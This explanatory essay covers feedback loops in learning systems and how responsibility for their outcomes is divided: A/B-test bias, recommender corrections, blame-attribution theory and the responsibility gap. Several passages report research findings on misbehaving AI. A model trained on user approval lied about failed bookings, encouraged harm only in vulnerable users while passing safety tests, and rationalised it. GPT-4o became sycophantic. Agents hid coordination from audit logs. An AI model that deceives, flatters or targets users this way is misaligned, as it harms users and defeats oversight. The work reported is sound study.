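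Si's own method, weighted training, lets both models learn from all the data, so neither has to discard half of the records. Suppose that half of users are in each group and that 60% of the videos shown to the treatment group are long, compared with 40% for the control group. A long video then has a 60% chance of coming from the treatment group. We give it a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 when we train the treatment model and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 when we train the control model. For short videos, the two weights are swapped. Each model then learns from the mix of videos that its own version would have shown.

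In practice, another model has to estimate these probabilities from each record's features. Si proves that, if the estimates are correct, no other weights that restore the right mix have a lower mean square. Si uses the mean square to measure how efficiently the method uses data. The false positive rate of 45% is far too high for routine use, although it was only 9% for viewing time and 11% for finishing rates.

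### Versions that benefit from each other's data

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the problem symbiosis bias and show that it can reverse the result of a test. In their model, a user's outcome has three parts: a direct part that depends on the version the user gets, one that depends on how useful the training data are, and one that depends on the number of items available.

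Suppose a new version recommends more unfamiliar videos, which directly lowers engagement by 1 point but produces more informative data. Training entirely on the new version's data adds 5 points for either version, while training only on the old version's data adds 2. A full release would therefore raise engagement by −1 + 5 − 2 = 2 points. In a test that pools the data, both versions gain the same 3.5 points, so the new version appears 1 point worse.

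Brennan and colleagues compare three designs that reduce this bias. A data-diverted test trains each version only on its own users. A co-diverted test also splits the catalog, so that each group sees only its own half of the items. A cluster-randomized test assigns whole groups of similar users to one version, because similar users have the most influence on each other's recommendations. Applying their formulas to our example gives:

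| Design | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Full release (the correct answer) | +2 |
| Pooled data | −1 |
| Data-diverted | +0.5 |
| Co-diverted, if both versions gain equally from a larger catalog | +0.5 |
| Cluster-randomized, if 80% of influence is within clusters | +1.4 |

Data diversion still understates the effect because each version learns from only half as much data as it would after a release. If the groups differ in size, the version with the smaller group is at a further disadvantage, which a company can avoid by running the test on two equal groups and leaving everyone else out of the analysis. Clustering doesn't reduce the amount of data, but it gives less precise estimates and works only if the clusters capture who influences whom.

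The best design depends on the algorithms. Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users and 1,000 items, and compared pairs of four recommendation algorithms. All three designs reduced the bias. Under the default settings, co-diversion reduced it most and clustering least. In the worst cases, a pooled test overestimated how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations almost tenfold, usually because the algorithm benefited from its competitor's exploration.

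Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the bias in a real test on a large recommender system. The treatment promoted recently published content, and the company assigned it by country to a quarter of the system. During the test, users in control countries watched more of the recent content if their country's past viewing was more similar to that of treated countries. Treated countries showed almost no such pattern. This is consistent with exploration in treated countries having affected recommendations in control countries. However, the company did not randomize how much the countries' tastes overlapped, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is not fully rigorous.

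The most useful point for attribution is that a good test has to preserve the feedback between a version and its own users, which is part of that version's effect, and break the feedback between two versions, which exists only because of the test.

### Correcting the data in a recommender

A/B tests compare versions of a recommender, but the recommender also has to learn users' preferences from data that its earlier recommendations helped to select. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives the example of two users who both like drama, while one also likes horror and the other science fiction. If the system happens to recommend drama first, both users rate it highly, so the system recommends more drama and may never learn that their tastes differ.

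One way to correct for the feedback loop is to unroll it into a causal graph. In this graph, past data influence new recommendations only through the system's estimate of each user's preferences, so adjusting for that estimate is enough. The system can calculate how likely it was to recommend each item, so it can make the adjustment by weighting each rating by the inverse of that probability, as in the correction for bandit data.

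This fails if the system never recommends the same film to a user twice, because a repeat then has probability zero. Krauth and colleagues' method, the causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL), fills such gaps with ratings from other times. It assumes that a recommendation has the same effect on a rating at any time, that recommending an item to one user does not immediately affect other ratings, and that the system could have recommended every item to every user at some point.

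In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.001 to 1.818, while the best earlier correction reached 1.896. In two other simulated environments, CAFL also predicted ratings better than an uncorrected recommender, but training on randomly chosen items usually worked even better.

Krauth and colleagues also used random data to measure the effect of the loop itself. They compared a recommender that learns from its own recommendations with one that makes recommendations in the same way but learns from randomly selected items. Any difference in outcomes between the two is the effect of feedback. In an environment built from real film ratings, feedback made different users' recommendations more alike, and CAFL reduced this effect. In the other environment, the recommender trained on random items gave users more similar recommendations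 than the one with feedback did, so the similarity must have come from something else, such as the type of model. CAFL increased the similarity there. Without the comparison, an observer could easily have attributed the similarity to the loop in both environments.

CAFL does not cover recommendations that change what people like. *When Predictions Shape Reality* distinguishes model feedback loops, in which earlier predictions determine which cases enter the data, from individual feedback loops, in which decisions change people. CAFL corrects for model feedback, but its causal graph has no arrow from past recommendations to users' true preferences, so it would treat a taste for drama acquired from recommendations as one the user always had.

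### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's explanation of GPT‑4o's sycophancy changed within a week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives one main cause, too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

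Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales" toward sycophancy, because together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept it in check. OpenAI thought user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

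Testing changes one at a time can miss an effect that appears only when they are combined. Suppose the main reward signal favors an honest answer over a flattering one by 3 points, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 1.2 points toward flattery. The honest answer still leads by 1.8 points after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.6 after all three.

The rollback is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the behavior, because OpenAI replaced the model within days while the product and its users stayed largely the same. But it does not show which of the three changes in the update were responsible. Separating their effects would require training and testing up to eight versions, one for each combination. OpenAI describes testing adjustments independently and then evaluating the combined model, but does not report any versions that left out one change at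 a time, which is why its account of the individual causes is tentative.

OpenAI's evidence before the release was mixed. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The company released the model because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

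The A/B test was also a weak check on the new reward signal. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had already trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would score well on both the reward signal and the A/B test. Randomization can establish that a new version caused more approval, but not that its responses deserved it.

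Press accounts suggest that user signals influenced more than this one update. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that a version labeled HH won the A/B tests because users returned more often, although the team responsible for the model's behavior considered it too sycophantic. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, citing people involved in training, reports that GPT-4o was trained on ChatGPT users' choices between two responses. It also reports that the model's popularity led engineers to keep using these signals in later updates, despite warnings from some staff. If these accounts are right, the loop also ran through the company's decisions, since a version's success with users determined how the company trained the next one.

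### Incentives to change one's own data

A recommender that is judged on its accuracy can improve by predicting its users better or by making its users easier to predict, for example by driving away people with unusual tastes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learner changes its users in this way. They call an incentive present if a behavior would improve performance, and hidden if the learner does not act on it. Ordinary retraining usually hides the incentive to change users, because each update fits the current data without accounting for how the new model will affect later data.

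They tested this with a repeated game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. Always cooperating earns 0 per round, and always defecting earns −0.5. The learner's objective is to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect. If it mostly cooperates, it is exploiting its influence on later rounds.

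Simple learners almost always defected. The researchers then kept the reward the same but used population-based training to choose between learners. This method runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The learners now often cooperated, especially in large populations. A learner that had cooperated in the previous round earned more in the current one, so it was more likely to survive and be copied.

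Q-learning, a standard algorithm, failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its moves, so most of its records of cooperating came from rounds after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. Its estimate of the value of cooperating therefore included the benefit of having cooperated in the previous round. This attribution error produced the same behavior as a deliberate long-term strategy would have.

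Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected users' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training improved its predictions faster than ordinary training did, but users' interests also changed faster and further. At equal accuracy, population-based training changed interests more than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%.

As a remedy, they regularly moved each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that another learner benefited from its earlier actions. This worked well in the game, except in some cases with small populations, but not in the news simulation. A company that repeatedly releases whichever version does best in A/B tests is also selecting between learners. These results suggest such selection could favor versions that change users, even if no single training run rewards changing them.

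### Training on simulated user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what a language model learns when users' approval is the reward. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, they had the model talk with simulated users, who were also language models, and then trained it to make well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely. They used the updated model in the next round.

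About 128,000 starting conversations covered four situations. In one, the model failed to book a ticket, but the user could not see the error. Users gave bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted support for them. It also learned to agree with extreme political views, and to leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, and they also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

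At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful responses. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of these vulnerable users in the therapy conversations to 2%. The model learned to recognize them from the conversation and encouraged harmful behavior in them, while responding appropriately to everyone else. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored the same as before training. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would expect to find two with vulnerable users and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

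Because the users were simulated, the experiments show what this kind of feedback can teach a model, but not how often real people give it. They also provide only limited evidence about incentives to change later data, because conversations lasted one or two turns and the reward covered only the current conversation. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to increase the harm significantly. Williams and colleagues therefore describe the behavior as gaming users' feedback, and distinguish it from deeper, more lasting changes to users' preferences.

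Removing the records that seemed responsible did not reliably solve the problem. Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter harmful conversations out of the training data in every round. This often reduced harmful behavior, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. Deleting the lies from a fixed log could not have revealed this, because the new tactic came from conversations the model collected after filtering began. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline ones that passed.

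Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up to 75% of the data. The examples did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.

The model's own explanations did not reliably identify the cause either. When Williams and colleagues let it reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although training had rewarded the user's approval. They conclude that developers need to examine responses to the kinds of users and conversations that appeared in training. Outside evaluators usually cannot do this because they lack the training data.

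## Dividing responsibility among the parts of a loop

Several parts of a system can each be necessary for an outcome. In our earlier example of a model that learned to flatter, three changes of 1.2 points each together let the flattering answer win by 0.6 points, so undoing any one of them would have reversed the result. If we blame each change for what would have been different without it, we assign the full blame three times. Philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists have proposed other rules, but two of the best known apply only to models without cycles.

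### Degrees of responsibility

Under the but-for test, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when there are more causes than the outcome needs. With four changes instead of three, the flattering answer leads by 1.8 points, and it still leads by 0.6 if we undo any one of them. The test then implies that none of the changes caused the flattery.

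In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern start from actual causation, a broader definition that Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl. An event is an actual cause if the outcome would depend on it after some change to other variables. If we undo any one of the four changes, each of the remaining three becomes decisive, so all four are actual causes.

The definition also has to exclude events that would have caused the outcome if something else hadn't caused it first. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, the shattering would have depended on Billy's throw. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The definition lets us hold that fact fixed, in which case Billy's throw makes no difference, so only Suzy's throw is a cause.

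An actual cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0.

| Changes toward flattery | Lead of the flattering answer | k | Degree of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2 | 1/3 |

Each voter in an 11–0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, because five others must switch before that voter's own vote is decisive. In a 6–5 election, each voter for the winner has degree 1. The degrees measure how close each cause came to being decisive, so they need not add up to 1. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that they broadly match how people allocate responsibility.

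Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, to take account of what people knew. A person's degree of blame is their expected degree of responsibility over the situations they considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. The one with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame 1/10. We can also calculate blame from what a person should have known. A doctor who didn't know about a drug's well-documented side effects has no blame by the first standard and a lot by the second.

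These definitions require a model without cycles, so a learning loop must first be unrolled over time. Suppose a model learned to flatter from 1,000 approving ratings, and any 600 would have been enough. We must remove 400 others before one rating becomes decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/401. But this calculation holds the remaining ratings fixed. A model that had learned from fewer ratings would have given different answers and received different ratings later, so k can depend on whether we use replay or recollection.

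Finding actual causes is also computationally hard in general. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses a tree search to find them when several agents act over time with incomplete information. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) studies why a simulated car with a neural-network controller crashes, treating each obstacle on the track as a possible cause. An exhaustive search becomes infeasible in complex scenes, so the method uses approximate degrees of responsibility to choose which obstacles to examine first.

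### Shares that add up to the whole

The Shapley value, from game theory, produces shares that do add up. We imagine the contributors joining one at a time, credit each with the difference it makes on joining, and average over every possible order. If v(S) is the result with only the group S present, the share of contributor i among n is:

share of i = sum over groups S without i of [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

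*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) compares the Shapley value with the degree of responsibility in a three-player example. Player 3 could have changed the outcome together with either player 1 or player 2, but no player could have changed it alone. All three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though player 3 is in both groups. The Shapley value assigns 1/6 each to players 1 and 2, and 2/3 to player 3.

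Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, apply such methods to teams whose decisions affect later situations. They divide up the inefficiency, which is the expected reward of the best joint policy minus that of the team's actual policy. They prove that no method can satisfy all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the blame adds up to the whole inefficiency.
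- Symmetry: agents whose changes would help equally get equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent whose changes would never help gets no blame.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent doesn't get more blame for switching to a policy that does at least as well, given what the others do.

A small example shows the conflict. A training team chooses between a standard method and a robust one, and a labeling team provides either careful or sloppy labels. The table gives the reward for each combination.

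| | Sloppy labels | Careful labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 2 | 10 |
| Robust method | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the labels are sloppy. If the training team uses the standard method, only the labeling team can improve the result, so that team receives all 8 points of blame under invariance and efficiency. If the training team uses the robust method, neither team can improve the result alone, but together they could gain 8 points, so each receives 4 points of blame under symmetry and efficiency. Switching to the robust method raises the training team's blame from 0 to 4 although the reward stays at 2, which violates performance monotonicity.

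The Shapley value satisfies the first three axioms and violates the fourth. If the robust method earned 3 with either kind of label, switching to it would improve the result from 2 to 3 but also raise the training team's Shapley blame from 0.5 to 3.5. A learner that adapts to poor data is in the same position as the training team, because it does better with the data it has but would benefit less from good data.

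Triantafyllou and colleagues tested several methods with four simulated agents that each choose action 0 or action 1. At each step, the team gets a reward of +1 if at least m agents choose action 1, and −1 otherwise. At the start, all four agents always choose action 0. The formulas give the following totals, as a percentage of the inefficiency.

| Agents needed (m) | Shapley | Marginal contribution | Banzhaf | Average participation |
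|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 400% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 150% | 73% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 150% | 33% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 7% |

Under marginal contribution, each agent's blame equals the improvement it could have made alone. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives every group of other agents the same weight. Average participation, which Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced, divides what each group could have gained equally among the members who matter to that gain, and averages over all groups. It never assigns more blame than there is, and it satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity. However, it leaves most of the blame unassigned when many agents have to change together.

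We often have to estimate what each agent's policy was. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that no agent should get more blame just because of that uncertainty. In their experiments, using a single best estimate usually broke this rule. They satisfy it by giving each agent the lowest blame it would get under any plausible set of policies, which leaves more of the total blame unassigned as uncertainty grows.

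These methods divide a team's average shortfall. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) instead uses actual causation to assign responsibility for particular events in a single run.

### Comparing an action with an alternative

We can also measure blame without dividing up a total. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley shares can give the most blame to whoever contributes most to a task. They define the blameworthiness of an action as the amount by which it raises the probability of a bad outcome, compared with a reference action:

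blameworthiness = max(0, probability with the action − probability with the reference action)

Qi and colleagues use essay grading as one of their case studies. A language model grades essays on its own when it is confident and passes the rest to a person. If this system gets 8% of grades wrong and human graders alone would get 5% wrong, using the system has a blameworthiness of 3 percentage points, the difference between the two error rates. Qi and colleagues multiply this by a discount factor because the system also saves effort. With a factor of 0.5, the result is 1.5 points.

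For an individual mistake, they assign responsibility as follows.

| Would people alone have made it? | Did the AI pass the case to a person? | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The AI and the designers of the rule for passing on cases |
| Yes | No | The AI and the designers of the rule for passing on cases |
| Yes | Yes | The person who decided |

In the middle row, asking a person would not have changed the outcome. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designers responsible because they judge the AI by what it should have considered, not by its actual effect. The table therefore combines a causal comparison with a duty to ask for help.

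Qi and colleagues restrict their framework to models without cycles, and a learning loop makes the reference harder to define. Graders who work with a model for months may adopt its habits, so their error rate from before the model arrived may differ from the rate they would have without it today.

### Why contributions in a loop overlap

In the loop example, extra football matches directly add one hour of viewing a week, and feedback eventually adds another four, for a total of five. The feedback requires two links: users have to respond to recommendations, and the service has to learn from viewing. Cutting either link removes all four hours, so adding together the effects of cutting each link would count the same four hours twice.

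| Part | Hours lost if we remove it | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Extra matches | 5 | 2.33 |
| Users' response | 4 | 1.33 |
| The service's learning | 4 | 1.33 |
| Total | 13 | 5 |

The Shapley value solves the counting problem by dividing the four hours equally among the three parts, since the feedback needs all of them. But the result depends on how we define the parts. Suppose the service's learning requires both a data team and a training team, and we count them separately. The matches, the users, the data team and the training team then get 1 hour each. The service's total share rises from 1.33 to 2 hours, although nothing in the system has changed.

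If users became slightly less responsive, so that b fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the matches would raise viewing by 3.33 hours instead of 5. Weakening the link by an eighth would remove a third of the rise, an effect that none of the numbers above measures. A developer who wants to dampen the loop would find this comparison more useful than any division of the five hours.

### One record, several explanations

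All these calculations require a causal model, and the record of one failure may fit several. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers a run with two errors that ended in failure. The record would look the same whether either error alone was enough to cause the failure, both were needed, or the second was harmless.

| Cause of the failure | If we correct only error 1 | Degrees of responsibility | Shapley shares |
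|---|---|---|---|
| Either error | The run still fails | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Both errors together | The run succeeds | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Error 1 alone | The run succeeds | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

Running the task again with one error corrected, and then with the other corrected, would distinguish the three explanations.

Diao and colleagues train language models that use tools by assigning blame for errors. A second model reviews each run, decides which actions were responsible for an error, and divides the penalty for a shared consequence equally among them. If an agent chooses the wrong product and later ignores a visible warning about it, each decision gets half of the penalty. Diao and colleagues use equal shares as a convention, because one cannot determine the true contributions from a single run. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a model trained with this method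 scored 9.5 percentage points higher than one trained only on the final reward. This result shows that the method is useful for training, but not that equal shares are causally correct.

Using blame as a training signal also adds another feedback path to the loop. Diao and colleagues construct a case in which training makes errors more common, even though an agent's reward for repairing its own error is smaller than the penalty for making it. The error and its repair depend on the same parameter, but the repair is much more sensitive to it. If the reward for a repair is half the penalty and the repair is six times as sensitive to the parameter, the reward pushes the parameter up by 0.375 times the penalty, while the penalty pushes it down by only 0.25 times, so the error becomes more likely.

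### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that some loops make it impossible to divide responsibility fairly at all. They model people and AI agents that influence one another and together produce an outcome. An allocation gives each of them a share of responsibility, and it has to meet four axioms:

- Attributability: only agents who causally affect the outcome get a share.
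- Foreseeability bound: an agent's share is no larger than the probability with which it could predict the outcome, given its action and what it knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one agent's share reaches some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

An AI agent's executive autonomy is the probability that it acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve. Its epistemic autonomy is the fraction of uncertainty in its beliefs that remains once the supervisor's beliefs are known. Its compound autonomy is the product of the two, and Λ is the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in cycles that include a person.

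The theorem has three main assumptions. An AI agent's policy is a mixture of a human-aligned policy and an autonomous one. An agent has some ability to foresee an outcome if and only if it affects that outcome. Finally, influences weaken as they travel around a cycle, so the equations have a single solution.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof starts with a cycle of n agents that includes at least one person and one AI agent. They choose an outcome that only those agents affect, so by attributability nobody else can get a share. They argue that no agent in the cycle can predict the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because every prediction depends on an AI agent whose behavior is partly hidden. The foreseeability bound then limits the sum of the shares to at most n · (1 − Λ). If Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, this total is below 1, which contradicts completeness. The proof doesn't use non-vacuity.

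With three agents, the threshold is 2/3. If Λ = 0.8, each share is at most 0.2, so the shares add up to at most 0.6 and at least 0.4 stays unassigned. In the paper's invented examples, a clinical system with Λ = 0.175 is well below the threshold, while a trading system with Λ = 0.621 is close to it.

### Testing the theorem

The weak step is the limit on prediction. Tibebu and Shemtaga first limit how much information an agent has about the outcome, and then conclude that the agent can't give the outcome a high probability. But anyone can predict a common outcome without information about the particular case. If harm occurs 90% of the time, an agent that knows only this will predict it with probability 0.9. An inequality in the paper's own appendix allows for this:

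predicted probability ≤ base rate + √(information / 2)

With no information, the limit is the base rate of 0.9, not 1 − Λ. The main argument leaves the base rate out.

We can turn this into a counterexample to the theorem as stated. Suppose a person and two AI agents form a cycle with weak links, and Λ = 0.8. Harm occurs about half the time, and the action of each of the three changes the probability of harm only slightly. Each can then predict harm with a probability of about 0.5, and the absence of harm equally well. Giving each a third of the responsibility satisfies all four axioms for both outcomes, provided the required minimum share is no more than a third.

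The claim that a fair allocation always exists below the threshold also fails. Suppose the AI agents have no autonomy, but harm is rare and happens mostly by chance, so nobody can predict it with a probability above 2%. Three shares then add up to at most 6%. To rule out such cases, Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the agents' predicted probabilities add up to at least 1. They take this from a legal test of causation, but it doesn't follow from their definitions. Whether a fair allocation exists can therefore depend more on how common the outcome is than on how autonomous the agents are.

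Their second measure, the interaction residual, has a different problem. They define it as the probability of the outcome minus the sum of the agents' individual effects. Since those effects are never negative, the residual can't exceed 1. But for three agents in a linear cycle with coefficients β₁, β₂ and β₃, they give the formula:

residual = β₁β₂β₃ / (1 − β₁β₂β₃)

If all three coefficients are 0.8, this equals 0.512/0.488, or about 1.05. The formula adds up the extra effect of every further trip around the loop, so it is a sensible measure of amplification but not a probability. For the video service, the same calculation gives 0.8/0.2 = 4, the hours of viewing due to feedback.

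Tibebu and Shemtaga are right that individual effects need not add up to the total effect, but this can also happen without a cycle. If either of two independent commands is enough to cause an accident, removing one changes nothing, so both individual effects are zero. If the accident needs both commands, each has the full effect and the sum is too large. Tibebu and Shemtaga treat systems without cycles as always governable, partly because they believe this problem doesn't arise in them.

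The foreseeability bound is also questionable as a principle. Its purpose of not blaming people for what they could not have known is plausible, but a predicted probability and a share of responsibility measure different things. Suppose a driver knowingly takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing someone, and someone dies. The bound would limit the driver's share to 0.001, even if nobody else was involved. Chockler and Halpern also take knowledge into account, but they average the degree of responsibility over the situations the person considered possible, without capping it at the probability of the outcome.

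Completeness is equally open to dispute, since degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that if only a fraction γ of responsibility must be assigned, the threshold rises to 1 − γ/n. With three agents and γ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.83, so a system with Λ = 0.8 falls below it. They also suggest assigning responsibility to groups, and note that the impossibility disappears if only the group as a whole has to affect the outcome.

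Their experimental results matched the theorem for all 3,000 randomly generated systems. But they calculated the unassigned share with the theorem's own formula, so the agreement confirms only that the formulas are consistent with each other. They acknowledge that the experiments don't test whether the model fits real systems.

Even if we repair the proof, the theorem shows little about systems that learn. The model holds policies fixed within each period, so its cycles consist of agents responding to one another. It doesn't cover a policy that changes with its own data. The result also depends on how we describe the system. The video service has a cycle in its equilibrium equations but none in its weekly ones, and in the weekly form it belongs to the class that Tibebu and Shemtaga consider governable at any level of autonomy. We can still conclude that if no agent's share of responsibility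 may exceed what it could foresee, and these limits add up to less than 1, some responsibility must stay unassigned.

### Re-running a logged incident

A more practical approach is to record what each agent did and test possible causes by rerunning the incident. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes such a system for groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The system stores these messages in a log that makes later changes detectable. The operator defines the harm as a condition on the record, such as a robot coming too close to a worker.

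Audita first discards commands whose effects never reached the harm. It then grades the remaining causes with a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. A required action that nobody took, such as an emergency stop, can also count as a cause. The system reports a cause only if rerunning the incident without it makes the harm less likely. Audita also checks whether the agent broke a duty that the operator registered in advance. An agent that caused harm while following its duties counts as involved but not culpable.

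In one test, a team of language models solved mathematics problems. The team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. The table shows how far each method's grades were from the correct ones, with zero meaning a perfect match.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model that reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 |
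| Shapley shares | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without them | 0.159 |

In 95% to 98% of the failures, a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility, so blaming a single component was almost always wrong. However, Du and Chen calculated the correct grades from the same kind of definition that Audita uses, including the duties, which puts Shapley shares at a disadvantage because they measure something else. Shapley shares still had a lower error than Audita with the smallest model family tested (0.041 versus 0.111).

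In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, Audita blamed no agent, while language-model judges always named one, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none". Audita lost its advantage when Du and Chen could not rerun the incident. On a benchmark of 184 static logs, a reduced version identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for the judges. This fits Diao and colleagues' argument that a single record is often not enough to distinguish between causal models.

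Du and Chen also found that when agents sent 31% of their coordination through channels the log didn't record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, although Audita still didn't assign too much blame to anyone. In all 600 trials with malicious insiders, the insiders made an innocent agent a real cause of harm, for example by issuing a dangerous command whenever that agent sent a message. Audita never labeled the innocent agent culpable, because the agent had broken no duty.

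This protection depends on the registered duties. Changing only the duties altered who was culpable in about 70% of cases. Du and Chen also prove that if agents can make honest mistakes while following the rules, no standard that relies on the record alone can both clear everyone who complied and catch every wrong output that caused harm.

All of this evidence comes from simulations, and Audita can check only a small number of possible causes. The computing time doubles with each additional candidate, so Audita can handle about eight within a second, while a training run may have millions of records.

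For a learning system, the method can trace how trained agents caused an incident, but not how training produced their behavior. During a re-run, agents can respond to the changed messages, much as a learner collects new data under recollection. But the model parameters must stay fixed for the results to be exact, so the agents don't learn anything different. To cover training, the log would have to include every update and the data behind it, and even then users' reactions couldn't be re-run exactly.

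Audita also requires harm to begin at a definite moment. If a model becomes slightly more flattering over hundreds of updates, there is no such moment unless the developer defines one, such as the first time the model's score on a sycophancy test passes a set limit.

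## Who answers for a system that keeps learning

Suppose a video service launches a recommender in January 2027 and retrains it every night on its users' clicks. At launch, 1% of the videos it recommends to teenagers promote extreme dieting. Teenagers click on these slightly more often than on other videos, so each night's training raises the odds of recommending one by 2%. That is too little to notice from one day to the next, but after 150 nights the share is 16%. A 16-year-old follows the advice and is hospitalized. The increase came from many clicks, none of which made a noticeable difference alone, and no engineer chose the videos.

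Even a complete causal account of this drift would leave open who should answer for it. Philosophers disagree about whether it is fair to blame anyone. Legislators have mostly avoided that question by deciding in advance who must take precautions and who must pay.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument runs as follows:

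1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, so the operator answers for the results if it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers if it does not.
3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Reinforcement learning removes the boundary between training and use, and because it works by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable.
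4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict what the machine will do in a particular situation. Part of their control passes to the environment, including the people who use the machine.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control to be responsible, and it would be unjust to blame anyone.

Matthias gives the example of an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had adjusted its own parameters to the building. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, so it needs a new way to deal with the harm they cause.

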